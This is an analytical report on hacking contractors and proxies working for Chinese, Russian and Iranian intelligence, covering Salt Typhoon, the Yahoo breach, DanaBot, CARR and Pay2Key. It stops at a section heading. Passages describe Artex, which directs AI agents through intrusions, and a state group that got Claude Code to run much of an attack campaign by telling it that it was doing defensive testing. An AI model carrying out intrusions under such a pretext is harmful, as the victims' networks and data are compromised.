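In one sentence about all three companies, the agencies write that the firms provide "cyber-related products and services" to Chinese intelligence, including several units of the army and the MSS. They do not specify which company supplied what, or to whom. Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong, for example, may have served the army, the MSS or both, and it could have supplied malicious software, rented servers, training or stolen data.

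A company can be linked to an intrusion even if its employees never touched the victim's network. i-Soon sold hacking tools to police officers who then used them without its help, and the agencies' wording would fit a similar arrangement here. The US Treasury made a stronger accusation against Sichuan Juxinhe when it sanctioned the company in January 2025, alleging direct involvement in break-ins at American telephone and internet companies. That accusation doesn't establish what Juxinhe's employees did or who gave them orders. For the other two companies, the joint warning supports only the weaker claim that they supplied Chinese intelligence services and had some connection with the campaign.

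The FBI made a more direct accusation in another case a year later. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reports that the bureau traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA to a private company in China. The hackers disguised their activity as regular network traffic and sold what they stole to China's intelligence services. If the FBI is right, a company that hacked for profit also avoided detection, at least for a time.

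### Years inside telephone networks

Published counts of Salt Typhoon's victims differ in scope. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies believe the group breached at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. The hackers allegedly gained access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and several Democratic leaders. In August 2025 the FBI gave a total that was not limited to telephone companies: at least 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries.

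If the campaign began in 2021, it ran for about three years before the American press reported the telephone breaches in autumn 2024, though the hackers may have been inside any one victim's network for much less time. The network equipment maker Cisco reported in February 2025 that the hackers had kept access in one case for more than three years. One case is not enough to tell how long access typically lasted, and this one may have drawn attention because it was unusually long.

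The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Routers are good places to hide because companies usually install their security software on ordinary computers and servers instead. The joint warning describes several ways in which the hackers avoided notice:

- They changed routers' settings so that their own connections could appear in the logs as coming from inside the victim's network.
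- On some routers they worked inside a container, a separate compartment for running programs that administrators rarely monitor closely.
- They deleted logs or switched logging off, and may have restored settings they had changed.
- They sent stolen data out through busy connections, where the extra traffic was hard to see.
- They broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to learn whether anyone had detected them.

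By August 2025, the agencies had not seen these hackers use any zero-days. The hackers used publicly known flaws, including one known since 2018, and sometimes got in with passwords as weak as "cisco". Unlike Hafnium, Salt Typhoon had no secret exploit that could leak and set off a similar rush of attacks.

The hackers went unnoticed partly because their victims had weak security. A company that leaves a flaw open for years, or never changes a default password, is probably not watching its routers closely either. The agencies also call the way the hackers first got in "a critical information gap". Some break-ins may have been cruder than what followed, but the evidence was gone by the time anyone looked.

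### A broad campaign that each victim barely saw

US officials have described the campaign as indiscriminate, according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI official says Chinese reliance on domestic firms for hacking is a weakness*. In its press release about the warning, CISA described a "deliberate and sustained campaign" to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure. Both descriptions can be accurate, because hackers can choose victims indiscriminately and still have a deliberate purpose.

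The hackers often attacked large numbers of exposed devices at the same time. They might break into a device whose owner did not interest them, because it could give them a route into a network that did. They could also return to the device later. They chose targets broadly but were careful once inside, so the intrusion was quiet for most victims.

Attacking many organisations still makes a campaign easier to discover. Suppose that 200 organisations each have an independent 1% chance per year of noticing the intruders. The chance that at least one notices within a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The 1% is invented, and a telephone company that notices an altered router might repair it and tell nobody, without discovering the worldwide campaign. But the calculation shows how hackers who are hard to detect in each network can still be unlikely to keep the whole operation secret.

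The hackers also showed some signs of sloppiness. They kept using similar names for their files of captured traffic, and they tended to open new connections on port numbers that followed a recognisable pattern. In some intrusions they ran a command that only restored a default setting, and the agencies could not explain why. These habits help defenders find other victims, but they are much weaker evidence of who the hackers were, since several teams could have followed the same written instructions. The agencies could not match the servers and hacked routers that the group worked from to any publicly known network of that kind, whereas servers and the names on domain registrations led analysts to i-Soon.

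Being named did not stop the group. Risky Bulletin's *Major scam kingpin arrested in Cambodia, extradited to China* relays a Financial Times report that Salt Typhoon got into email systems used by staff of several US House committees, including those on China, intelligence and the armed services. The intrusions were detected in December 2025, about four months after the joint warning.

### Did the companies' mistakes expose the campaign?

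Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, thinks the companies were a weakness. "These enabling companies, they failed," he told CyberScoop in the week of the warning. He described what amounts to a principal-agent problem, in which Beijing uses private firms in an "unregulated system" and has too little control over what they do. He argued that the firms' mistakes gave investigators an opening.

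The argument is plausible, but the FBI has not described the mistakes. They could include the repeated file names and port numbers, though the agencies do not attribute these to any company's staff. The FBI may be withholding details to protect its sources or a continuing investigation. It also benefits if Chinese officials come to see their suppliers as a liability, and Bilnoski promised in the same interview to keep exposing them.

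"Exposed" could also mean two things here. The companies' mistakes may have revealed the intrusions themselves, or they may have helped investigators link the companies to intrusions that victims had already found. In the second case, the companies' sloppiness did not make the hacking easier to detect.

Bilnoski also called them "shell companies", which makes the argument harder to follow because a shell company has little or no business of its own. If these were really front companies, the people who made the mistakes may have been intelligence officers, in which case weak control over outsiders would not explain the mistakes.

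To confirm the FBI's account, an indictment or technical report would have to identify a specific error, such as an employee renting a server through a personal account. It would also have to show that the error led investigators to the company and that the employee was not a state officer. Contracts or messages could show whether the intelligence services had set rules about such practices. Even then, showing that outsourcing caused the error would require a comparison with state officers doing similar work.

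A leak could supply some of this evidence, as it did for i-Soon. A seller on DarkForums, an online market for stolen data, has already offered what SpyCloud, a Texas security company, calls the "Salt Typhoon Data Leak". SpyCloud thinks the samples are useful for studying Chinese contractors, but they are small compared with earlier leaks such as i-Soon's. Sellers also have an incentive to link their data to a well-known group, whether or not the link is real.

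### Artex, an AI tool that runs an attack

In November 2026 Microsoft reported that Salt Typhoon had begun to use Artex, a tool that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. (An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps.) A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help defenders test their own security, but attackers adopted it within weeks.

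IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises how Artex works, based on research by the security company Wiz. A person enters a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, and others carry it out with ordinary security-testing programs. They add each result to a shared map, which the planning agent uses to decide what to try next. Artex has no AI model of its own, so it has to use an outside one. In one campaign, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the hackers used DeepSeek's model and another commercial one.

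Attacks using Artex quickly became numerous. Hackers targeted South Korean banks in late September 2026 and Japanese companies in October. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reports that Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, targeted hundreds of organisations in a campaign involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing customers' computers. The hackers gained privileged access to some of these organisations.

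Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used the tool: Salt Typhoon, Storm-0940, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. "Sleet" is Microsoft's word for North Korean groups. Microsoft thinks the hackers use Artex to speed up work they were already doing, such as looking for weak points, attacking passwords and breaking into web applications.

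Artex is a noisy tool for a group that had spent years avoiding notice, but hackers can use such a tool to find a way in and then work slowly by hand. Internet-facing systems receive so many automated attacks that one more may not stand out. The name Salt Typhoon may also cover several teams, and the team using Artex may not be the one that hid in telephone companies' routers.

### The breaches of US agencies

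On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent breaches of government networks. The table draws on two accounts of that report, Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) and Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026).

| Agency | System | What officials and press reports have said |
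|---|---|---|
| CIA and other spy agencies | Unclassified system for analysing publicly available information | Officials "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers broke in |
| FBI | National Crime Information Center, a database that police use across the country | China-linked hackers using Artex the likely culprits |
| Agriculture Department | Online systems for paying farmers | Outages; China-linked hackers using Artex the likely culprits |

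The officials said that AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. It was not clear how serious any of them were. The officials told the Times that the CIA system was not classified, though some coverage described it as classified. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post, notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that China has historically denied cyberespionage.

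No public evidence establishes that a contractor took part. "China-linked" and "China-affiliated" could describe an MSS officer, a company's employee or a freelancer hoping for a sale. Salt Typhoon's use of Artex does not connect the group to these breaches, because many other hackers use it too.

### Why speed costs stealth

Artex sends many kinds of requests in a short time, tries variations when something fails, and moves to the next stage as soon as something works. Greig reports Microsoft's finding that an attack can go from a first look at the target to lasting, privileged access in minutes. The burst of traffic from a single source is also the most reliable sign that someone is using the tool. Hackers who want to stay hidden instead try few things and leave long gaps between them, so that each attempt looks like ordinary use.

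Constantin quotes Joe Lin, the chief executive of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, as saying, "You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth." Lin thinks fast attacks also lose depth. That matters to a group like Salt Typhoon, which wants to follow its targets' calls and movements for years. Hackers who want only one file can tolerate more noise, because they may have the file before anyone reads the alert.

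How much noise Artex makes depends partly on how people use it. Microsoft says that Artex does nothing to hide its activity by default. Users can change the internet addresses they attack from, and many do, to get past simple filters. They could presumably also slow the agents down, but they would lose much of what makes Artex attractive.

Some Artex users have been careless as well as noisy. CrowdStrike studied a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda, which used the tool against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in the 11 days from 17 October 2026, a single server running Artex attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The server sometimes exposed the hackers' tools, target files and agents' transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts.

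The group succeeded despite its own poor security. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East. The transcripts also point to a new source of evidence. Hackers have to give an AI agent instructions, so its records may show what they wanted in more detail than investigators could infer from a victim's network, though not necessarily who was paying them. The case does not settle whether AI tools make contractors in general noisier than state hackers, since state officers can use the same tools.

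### A tool that anyone can copy

The engineer closed the source code on 8 October 2026, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times on GitHub, according to IntelFusions. Many of those copies may never have been used in an attack. At least one Chinese company has since begun selling access to a version of the tool. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found over 1,400 running copies exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) warns that people with minimal computer skills can use it.

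Finding ShadowPad, an earlier shared tool, suggested a group with ties to the Chinese state, though it did not identify a particular company. Finding Artex does not suggest ties to the Chinese state, even though its author is Chinese, because criminals and the two North Korean groups that Microsoft named use it too.

The use of Artex in all three breaches was by itself weak evidence of Chinese involvement, although the New York Post called it a major sign, according to Inquisitr. It might have been stronger evidence in July 2026, when few people had the tool, than in November, when groups from at least two countries were using it. The officials may have had better evidence, since they became more confident as they investigated. SpyCloud, for example, shared research with the Times about a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Unlike a public tool, a server can help identify a person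 or company through its payment records, its other uses and the files on it.

A contractor using Artex leaves much the same traces as a teenager, a criminal gang or an intelligence officer using it. The intrusion is easier to notice but may be harder to attribute. This makes Artex useful to a state that wants to deny an intrusion, even if the hackers chose it only for its speed.

In November 2025, before Artex existed, Anthropic reported a similar campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The hackers had told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive testing. i-Soon's staff also called their hacking "penetration testing", but that is not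 evidence that a contractor ran this campaign, and Anthropic did not name a company.

Because the hackers depended on Anthropic's service, the company could examine their requests, close their accounts and warn the victims. Artex users can switch to another developer's model if one cuts them off, or run a freely available model on their own machines, where no developer can see their requests.

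## Russian and Iranian services working with criminals

Chinese agencies have mostly bought hacking from companies that also do ordinary business. Russian and Iranian intelligence services have also worked with people who already made their living from fraud, theft or ransom. A service can direct these criminals by choosing their targets, pay them for results, protect them from arrest, or tolerate crimes that it could stop. It can do several of these at once, but evidence that it did one does not show that it did the others.

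### How the Yahoo breach worked

In 2014, hackers copied a large part of the user database of Yahoo, which had more than a billion users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, an indictment made public in March 2017, charges two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two criminal hackers over the breach. The officers were Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior, Igor Sushchin. The hackers were Alexsey Belan, who lived in Russia, and Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada. The department's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* adds that the officers' FSB unit dealt with the FBI on cybercrime.

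US grand juries had already charged Belan in 2012 and 2013 over break-ins at three online retailers and similar companies. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Interpol then circulated a request for his arrest to countries including Russia, but the FSB officers allegedly put him to work instead of arresting him.

The hackers got into Yahoo's network in early 2014. Belan found the user database and the tool that Yahoo's staff used to manage accounts. In November and December he copied at least part of the database, which covered more than 500 million accounts. It contained names, phone numbers and backup email addresses, but no emails.

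To read someone's mail, the hackers forged a login cookie that made Yahoo's servers treat them as already logged in. This required a secret value that Yahoo stored for each account and replaced whenever the user changed the password, so the forged cookie failed if the user had changed it since the database was stolen. Investigators compared the failed attempts with the dates of password changes and confirmed that the hackers were using the database copy from early November 2014.

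The hackers opened more than 6,500 accounts this way, or about one in 77,000 of those in the stolen data. They could pick out a company's employees by searching for backup email addresses at that company. Their targets included Russian journalists, White House staff, and diplomats and former ministers from countries bordering Russia. Other targets included Russian officials and the staff of a Russian investment bank where Sushchin was working undercover as head of information security.

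The officers did some of the hacking themselves. Dokuchaev forged cookies and sent Sushchin instructions for using them. In April 2015 the group broke into an account that it wrongly believed belonged to a senior officer of the bank, so intelligence officers, like contractors, can break into the wrong account.

### What Belan and Baratov got from the FSB

When a target had an account with Google or another provider, Dokuchaev hired Baratov to obtain the password. Baratov used fake login pages, sent proof that he had access, and handed over the password once he was paid. The two hackers had very different arrangements with the FSB, according to the indictment and Baratov's later plea.

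| | Belan | Baratov |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the officers | Access to Yahoo's network, the database and forged cookies | At least 80 named accounts at other providers, at least 50 of them at Google |
| Payment | No fee specified | About $100 for each account opened |
| Protection | No arrest in Russia, and inside information on FSB investigations | None alleged |
| Other crime | Several frauds using the access to Yahoo | Hacking for other customers |

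Even if all 80 attempts had succeeded, Baratov would have earned only about $8,000, less than the lowest price i-Soon allegedly charged for a single mailbox.

Belan's reward seems to have been safety and the chance to steal. In November 2014, while he was getting the officers into Yahoo, he altered its search engine so that people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs ended up at an online pharmacy, which paid him a commission. He also searched users' mail for credit card numbers and gift cards. Between March and July 2015 he forged cookies, up to tens of thousands at a time, for a scheme that stole the contacts of more than 30 million accounts so that spammers could pose as people the victims knew.

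The officers allegedly helped Belan as well as tolerating his crimes. In July 2016 Dokuchaev allegedly sent him information about FSB investigations and about the bureau's use of informants against hackers whose servers were hard to trace. Fortune (2017) reports that US officials also said the officers had let the hackers use the Yahoo data for scams. But the indictment quotes no message in which an officer approves a particular fraud, so the evidence that the officers protected Belan is stronger than the evidence that they authorised his frauds.

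It is also unclear whether the officers were acting for the FSB or for themselves. Emptywheel's *The Yahoo Indictment* notes that Russia had charged Dokuchaev with treason in December 2016, so his own government evidently did not regard him as a reliable agent. But prosecutors allege that a third officer, the most senior in the unit, joined in spying on a former minister of a neighbouring country and his wife, which makes a private venture by two officers less likely.

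### Two and a half years inside Yahoo

The hackers had access to Yahoo's network from early 2014 until September 2016. They were fairly careful to hide their activity, using a program that deleted traces from Yahoo's logs, renting servers in many countries and registering email accounts under false names.

But the US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2018 that Yahoo's security staff had learned of the database theft within days, in December 2014. Yahoo did not tell the public until September 2016. The hackers' long access was therefore due partly to their stealth and partly to the company's response.

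As with APT41's thefts, Belan's private crime used the same access as the state's spying, and it was potentially much noisier. The spam scheme involved more than 4,000 times as many accounts as the hackers opened to read. It also required Belan to run his own program on Yahoo's computers to produce the cookies, which gave the company another chance to find the intruders. The FSB ran the risk that the scheme would expose its operation, though prosecutors do not allege that it did.

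### What Baratov's plea proved

Canadian police arrested Baratov on 14 March 2017. They could not reach the other three, who were in Russia. Baratov had also been easy to find. Krebs on Security wrote that he apparently did not try to hide his tracks.

The grand jury had already charged Baratov in February, before his arrest. After the arrest, he gave up his right to fight extradition, and he pleaded guilty in November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Hacker Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Pleads Guilty* reports that he admitted agreeing to hack at least 80 accounts for one of the FSB officers, and hacking more than 11,000 accounts in total since about 2010. The FSB's orders therefore made up less than 1 percent of his business. An investigator who looked only at his victims would have taken him for an ordinary criminal with many customers.

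Baratov's plea is good evidence of the tasks, the method and the payments, but weaker evidence that the Russian state was the customer, because he may not have known. American investigators said he had worked for Russian spies "unwittingly", according to Chat News Today's *Karim Baratov sentenced to five years for major Yahoo security breach*. If so, he could confirm that a customer had paid for access to these accounts, but investigators needed other evidence that the customer was Dokuchaev and that Dokuchaev worked for the FSB.

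In May 2018 a judge sentenced Baratov to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, which took all his remaining assets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*. Prosecutors had asked for 94 months and his lawyers for 45 (Carrier Management, 2018). Belan had done far more damage but stayed free because he lived where the FSB could protect him. Using a hacker abroad who did not know who his customer was cost the FSB little money and limited what he could reveal, but the FSB could not keep him out of prison.

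### DanaBot, a criminal tool with a spying version

Whereas the FSB used criminals' labour in the Yahoo case, a later case concerns criminals' software, the malware DanaBot, which stole passwords and hijacked online banking sessions. Its developers rented it to other criminals from 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*, published in May 2025, reports that DanaBot infected more than 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the FBI found at least 40 customers, who paid $3,000 to $4,000 a month.

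The developers stopped advertising DanaBot on Russian criminal forums in June 2020. According to prosecutors, a second version appeared in January 2021 for use against diplomats, soldiers, government bodies and non-governmental organisations. It recorded everything that happened on an infected computer and sent the data to a separate server from the one used for fraud. Its users stole diplomats' correspondence, details of embassies' financial transactions, and summaries of one country's dealings with the United States.

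Uren (2025), in *Russia's Cybercriminals and Spies Are Officially in Cahoots*, treats the charges as rare concrete evidence of a relationship that outsiders had long suspected. The choice of victims suggests an intelligence customer, since embassy summaries are of little use for bank fraud. But the indictment attributes the spying to "unindicted co-conspirators", and the Justice Department's announcement does not name a Russian agency. One of the two alleged leaders, Artem Kalinkin, was an engineer at the state-owned energy company Gazprom, but Gazprom employs so many people that his job there is weak evidence of intelligence work.

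Some of the espionage victims were in Russia and Belarus. The customer could still have been the Russian state, since the FSB officers in the Yahoo case also spied on many Russians. The public evidence does not establish what the arrangement was. An agency may have commissioned the second version, rented it like any other customer or obtained it in return for protection.

Like the Jewelbug hackers, members of the DanaBot gang infected their own computers, sometimes to test the malware and sometimes by accident. Their passwords and other personal data ended up with the stolen information on the gang's servers, which the FBI seized in 2022. These errors revealed the identities of many of the defendants, but not of whoever received the diplomats' mail.

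Krebs on Security describes an earlier case in which the creator of ZeuS, a program used in many bank thefts, made a special version that searched computers in Ukraine for words likely to appear only in secret documents. Malware that thousands of criminals have used suits a spy because a victim who finds it will probably suspect a thief.

### "Hacktivists" with state money

Hacktivists are hackers who attack for a political cause. The pro-Russian hacktivist group KillNet seems mostly to direct itself, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking* (December 2025) describes two other pro-Russian groups as state-sponsored.

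The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, allegedly "founded, funded, and directed" the first group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors link to at least one GRU officer, told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. The officer's organisation also paid for criminal services, including subscriptions to businesses that flood websites with traffic for a fee, so the state was indirectly funding ordinary criminals.

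At times CARR had more than 100 members, some of them children. It broke into the controls of drinking water systems in several US states and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons. In November 2024 its attack on a meat plant in Los Angeles spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and caused an ammonia leak. These attacks did not need much skill. US agencies said such groups look for industrial equipment that is exposed to the internet and has minimal security.

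The second group is NoName057(16). Its members allegedly included employees of a Russian information technology organisation created in 2018 on the president's order, supposedly to keep the internet safe for young people. They helped write the group's attack program, DDoSia, and built the network it ran on. Volunteers around the world installed the program and let the group's leaders use their computers to flood chosen websites with traffic. NoName published a daily ranking of the most active volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency.

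Prosecutors call CARR "state-sponsored" and NoName "state-sanctioned". The second label could mislead readers who know Maurer's categories, because in his sense a state that sanctions hacking only lets it happen. Staff at a state organisation allegedly built NoName's attack tool, which is much closer to running the operation, even though the volunteers could leave whenever they liked.

The evidence comes from the prosecution of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian who was extradited to the United States in 2025. She pleaded not guilty in both cases, with trials scheduled for February and April 2026. The US Treasury had already sanctioned two Russians in July 2024, whom it identified as CARR's leader and one of its main hackers.

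### Why these groups publicise their attacks

Both groups used the messaging service Telegram to claim hundreds of attacks. CARR, which had more than 75,000 followers there, posted photos and videos of its break-ins, and NoName posted proof that its victims' websites were down.

A group that wants to frighten the public or punish a country for helping Ukraine deliberately draws attention to its attacks, unlike a spy stealing email, who loses the source once the victim notices. Knocking a government website offline for an afternoon has little practical effect, so most of the attack's value comes from the publicity. Publicity also attracts volunteers, and NoName's ranking gave them a reason to attack more.

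A public claim of responsibility can also help the sponsor. It immediately gives journalists and victims a group of angry patriots to blame, while the officer who chose the type of target stays hidden behind an alias.

The figure of hundreds of attacks comes from the groups' own claims, which are poor evidence of how much damage they did because groups can easily exaggerate. The accounts of spilled water and spoiled meat come from prosecutors' allegations.

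### Iranian hackers who sold access to ransomware gangs

Iran's best documented case resembles APT41 more than the Yahoo case, because the same hackers did both the spying and the crime. Security companies call the group Pioneer Kitten, Fox Kitten or Lemon Sandstorm. *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations*, which CISA and two other US agencies published on 28 August 2024, describes the group spying for Iran and helping criminals carry out ransomware attacks.

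The group stole sensitive technical data from organisations in countries such as Israel and Azerbaijan, in support of the Iranian government. Separately, it broke into American schools, hospitals, banks and local governments and made money from the access. At first it offered the access for sale on criminal markets. Later it worked directly with members of three ransomware operations, NoEscape, Ransomhouse and ALPHV, helping them lock victims' files and plan the extortion in return for a percentage of the ransom.

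The FBI thought the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work. Its one stated reason was that the hackers had expressed concern about the government monitoring their cryptocurrency. The hackers hid their nationality from the gangs they worked with and, if the FBI is right, were deceiving their employer too.

The FBI's inference is reasonable but rests on fairly little evidence. People who worry that officials will see their income may fear punishment, or only that someone will demand a share. Some officials could also have known and said nothing. The evidence makes it unlikely that Tehran ordered the ransomware attacks but does not rule out that it tolerated them.

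In a notice to its members, the American Hospital Association (2024) argued instead that the break-in that leads to such an attack is state-sponsored, "sanctioned or not". Whether a government sanctioned the attacks still matters to anyone trying to stop them. A government that ordered them might respond to threats or negotiation, whereas one that did not know would first have to find out what its hackers were doing. The question may well seem unimportant to a hospital, because its patients suffer either way and the intruders learned or practised their trade in a state's service.

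The second business made the group much easier to notice. The group scanned the internet for devices with known flaws, and the FBI judged that it chose victims mainly because they had such devices. Once it sold the access, a ransomware gang controlled how noticeable the intrusion was. The hackers could also be careless, naming one of the accounts they created on victims' networks "John McCain".

The group used the name of an Iranian company, Danesh Novin Sahand, probably as cover, so it is unclear whether its members were state employees, contractors or something in between. The term "moonlighting" is accurate only if they had state jobs.

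### Pay2Key and the 2026 war

The same group had run an operation called Pay2Key in late 2020. The FBI concluded that its aim was to undermine confidence in Israel's computer security, although the group made it look like extortion by posting stolen files online and taunting the victims on social media. Investigators traced some ransom payments to an Iranian exchange that required customers to have an Iranian identity number, according to Beazley Security's *Pay2Key Iranian-Linked Ransomware is Back, Back Again* (2026).

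Pay2Key returned in 2025 as a ransomware service that other criminals could join. The Record's *Iranian ransomware group offers bigger payouts for attacks on Israel, US* reports that partners who attacked Israel or the United States could keep a larger share of the ransom. This is an unusual way to direct criminals, because the larger share steers them toward the sponsor's enemies without anyone having to give them orders or even know who they are. Such direction is also hard to prove, because the offer resembles a normal business decision.

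In late February 2026, shortly before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Pay2Key hit an American healthcare organisation. The intruders controlled an administrator's account for about a week, then encrypted the network in roughly three hours and wiped the logs. Investigators found no sign that they had stolen data, although the missing logs make this hard to confirm. Researchers suggested that the group may have become more interested in destruction than in money, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

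Fortune (2026) went further and reported that the hackers never demanded a ransom. This is hard to reconcile with Beazley Security's analysis, in which the malware opens a note telling the victim how to pay. Perhaps the hackers did not follow the note with a negotiation. The note is weak evidence of motive because it is built into the malware.

It is also uncertain who was behind the attack. In October 2025 someone offered the whole Pay2Key operation for sale at 0.15 bitcoin, and the group's apparent account on X repeated the offer weeks later. Nobody outside the group knows whether it found a buyer. The price was very low for a group that claimed more than $8 million in ransoms, so either the claim was inflated or the sellers were not seeking a commercial price. The group was also recruiting on Russian-language forums, and a Russian security company reported attacks on small Russian firms.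 The timing fits an Iranian motive, but a Russian-speaking partner working for 80 percent of the ransom could also have carried out the attack.

### Iranian intelligence behind criminal and activist names

Other Iranian hackers have used criminals' tools without, as far as anyone knows, becoming criminals themselves. Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) describes several cases involving Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS). In one, an October 2025 attack on Israel's Shamir Medical Center appeared to be the work of Qilin, a ransomware business that rents its tools to partners. Israeli officials later blamed Iran. Check Point thinks using Qilin gave the hackers a disguise and working tools at a time when earlier attacks had made Israeli hospitals more alert.

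MuddyWater, a group that US authorities say is part of the ministry, has also used criminal malware. The security company Rapid7 investigated an apparent Chaos ransomware attack and attributed it to MuddyWater, according to The Record's *Iranian government hackers using Chaos ransomware as cover, researchers say*. Unlike Pioneer Kitten, whose state hackers hid their extortion from the state, MuddyWater probably used extortion to hide espionage.

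Shared criminal tools can also lead investigators to see connections that don't exist. Some researchers linked MuddyWater to a criminal malware service called CastleLoader because both had signed their programs with certificates in the same names. Check Point thinks the two may have bought the certificates from the same seller.

The most damaging attack of the war came from a supposed activist group. Cybersecurity Dive reports that on 11 March 2026 hackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, a Michigan medical technology company, and briefly disrupted its manufacturing, ordering and shipping. The group, which calls itself Handala, claimed the attack as revenge for suspected US strikes that had killed Iranian schoolchildren.

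CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that Handala is one of several public identities used by a hacking unit of the MOIS, and the US government says it is not an independent group. The Record describes a 40-page FBI warrant that links these identities to operations going back to 2022. If this is correct, the activists were the ministry's own hackers under another name, so the ministry had no outsiders to direct, pay, protect or tolerate. CARR, by contrast, had real members whom the GRU allegedly steered.

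Despite the disguise, the Justice Department publicly blamed the ministry and seized four of its web domains on 19 March, eight days after the attack. In the Yahoo case, more than two years passed between the database theft and the charges against the FSB officers. But investigators had been following Handala's operators for years, so the faster response reflects that earlier work as well as the noise of the attack.

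Handala also continued after it was exposed. Its website was back online within a day of being seized. By June 2026, according to Recorded Future (2026), the ministry was probably also using the name for a supposed network of people who threatened physical violence.

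## Are contractors and proxies louder than a state's own hackers?

US officials often describe China's hired hackers as noisy. In March 2025, when prosecutors announced charges against i-Soon's staff and several freelancers, Sue Bai of the Justice Department accused Chinese officials of "directing and fostering indiscriminate and reckless attacks", according to TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network*. The Justice Department has also complained that contractors "cast a wide net". But neither statement compares contractors with hackers on the state's payroll, who may behave the same way.

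### The cases side by side

The table adds three cases to those in earlier sections. *Hand and Glove* (2025), from the Berlin research institute SWP, describes the Chinese contractor Sichuan Silence and the GRU's Unit 74455, which released the destructive program NotPetya in 2017. The figures for the Chinese army's Unit 61398 come from Mandiant (2013), which called the group APT1, and from Lawfare's summary of the same findings, *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*.

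| Hackers | Victims | Main methods | Time before detection | Errors | Private crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon (contractor) | In at least 22 countries | Phishing, malware common to many Chinese groups | Mostly unknown; some access lasted months | Staff names on domain registrations, reused servers | None alleged apart from selling data |
| Chengdu 404 and associates (contractor) | More than 100 alleged | Tampered software updates, newly published flaws | From 15 days to nearly five years | Reused server and email address | Game currency, cryptojacking, ransom |
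| Xu and Zhang (closely directed contractors) | Own total unknown | Exchange zero-days, web shells | At least four weeks | Distinctive web shells, written reports to an officer | None alleged |
| Salt Typhoon (companies' role unclear) | At least 200 US organisations | Old flaws and weak passwords on routers | More than three years in one case | Repeated file names and port numbers | None reported |
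| Sichuan Silence (contractor) | 81,000 firewalls targeted | Zero-day | Defenders reacted during the attack | Dangerous attempt at a cover-up | Ransomware, apparently as cover |
| Belan and FSB officers | 500 million Yahoo accounts copied, 6,500 opened | Stolen database, forged cookies | Yahoo learned of the database theft within days | Broke into a wrong account | Spam, pharmacy and gift card schemes |
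| Pioneer Kitten (employment unclear) | Schools, hospitals, banks, local governments | Known flaws in exposed devices | Unknown | Account named "John McCain" | Share of ransoms |
| CARR (proxy group of the GRU) | Hundreds of attacks claimed | Exposed industrial equipment, floods of traffic | None; the group publicised its attacks | Little effort to hide | None alleged |
| Unit 61398 (army) | At least 141 organisations | Own tools for stealing email | Access lasted 356 days on average | Traceable phone numbers and usernames | None reported |
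| Unit 74455 (GRU), NotPetya | No limit on its spread | Self-spreading malware resembling ransomware | Almost none, because it destroyed data | Spread beyond control, by design | None; the ransom demand was a disguise |

The victim counts are not comparable, because some are for organisations, some for accounts and some for devices that hackers only tried to enter. The times are not comparable either, because the figure for Unit 61398 is how long the hackers kept access, whereas the figure for Xu and Zhang is the period before other groups joined in.

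Even so, the table does not show a clear division between outsiders and officers. Contractors went unnoticed for anywhere from weeks to years. Soldiers and i-Soon employees both left personal details in registrations that investigators could trace. Private crime is the only behavior found solely among the outsiders, and several of them have no record of it.

### How outsourcing could make hacking louder

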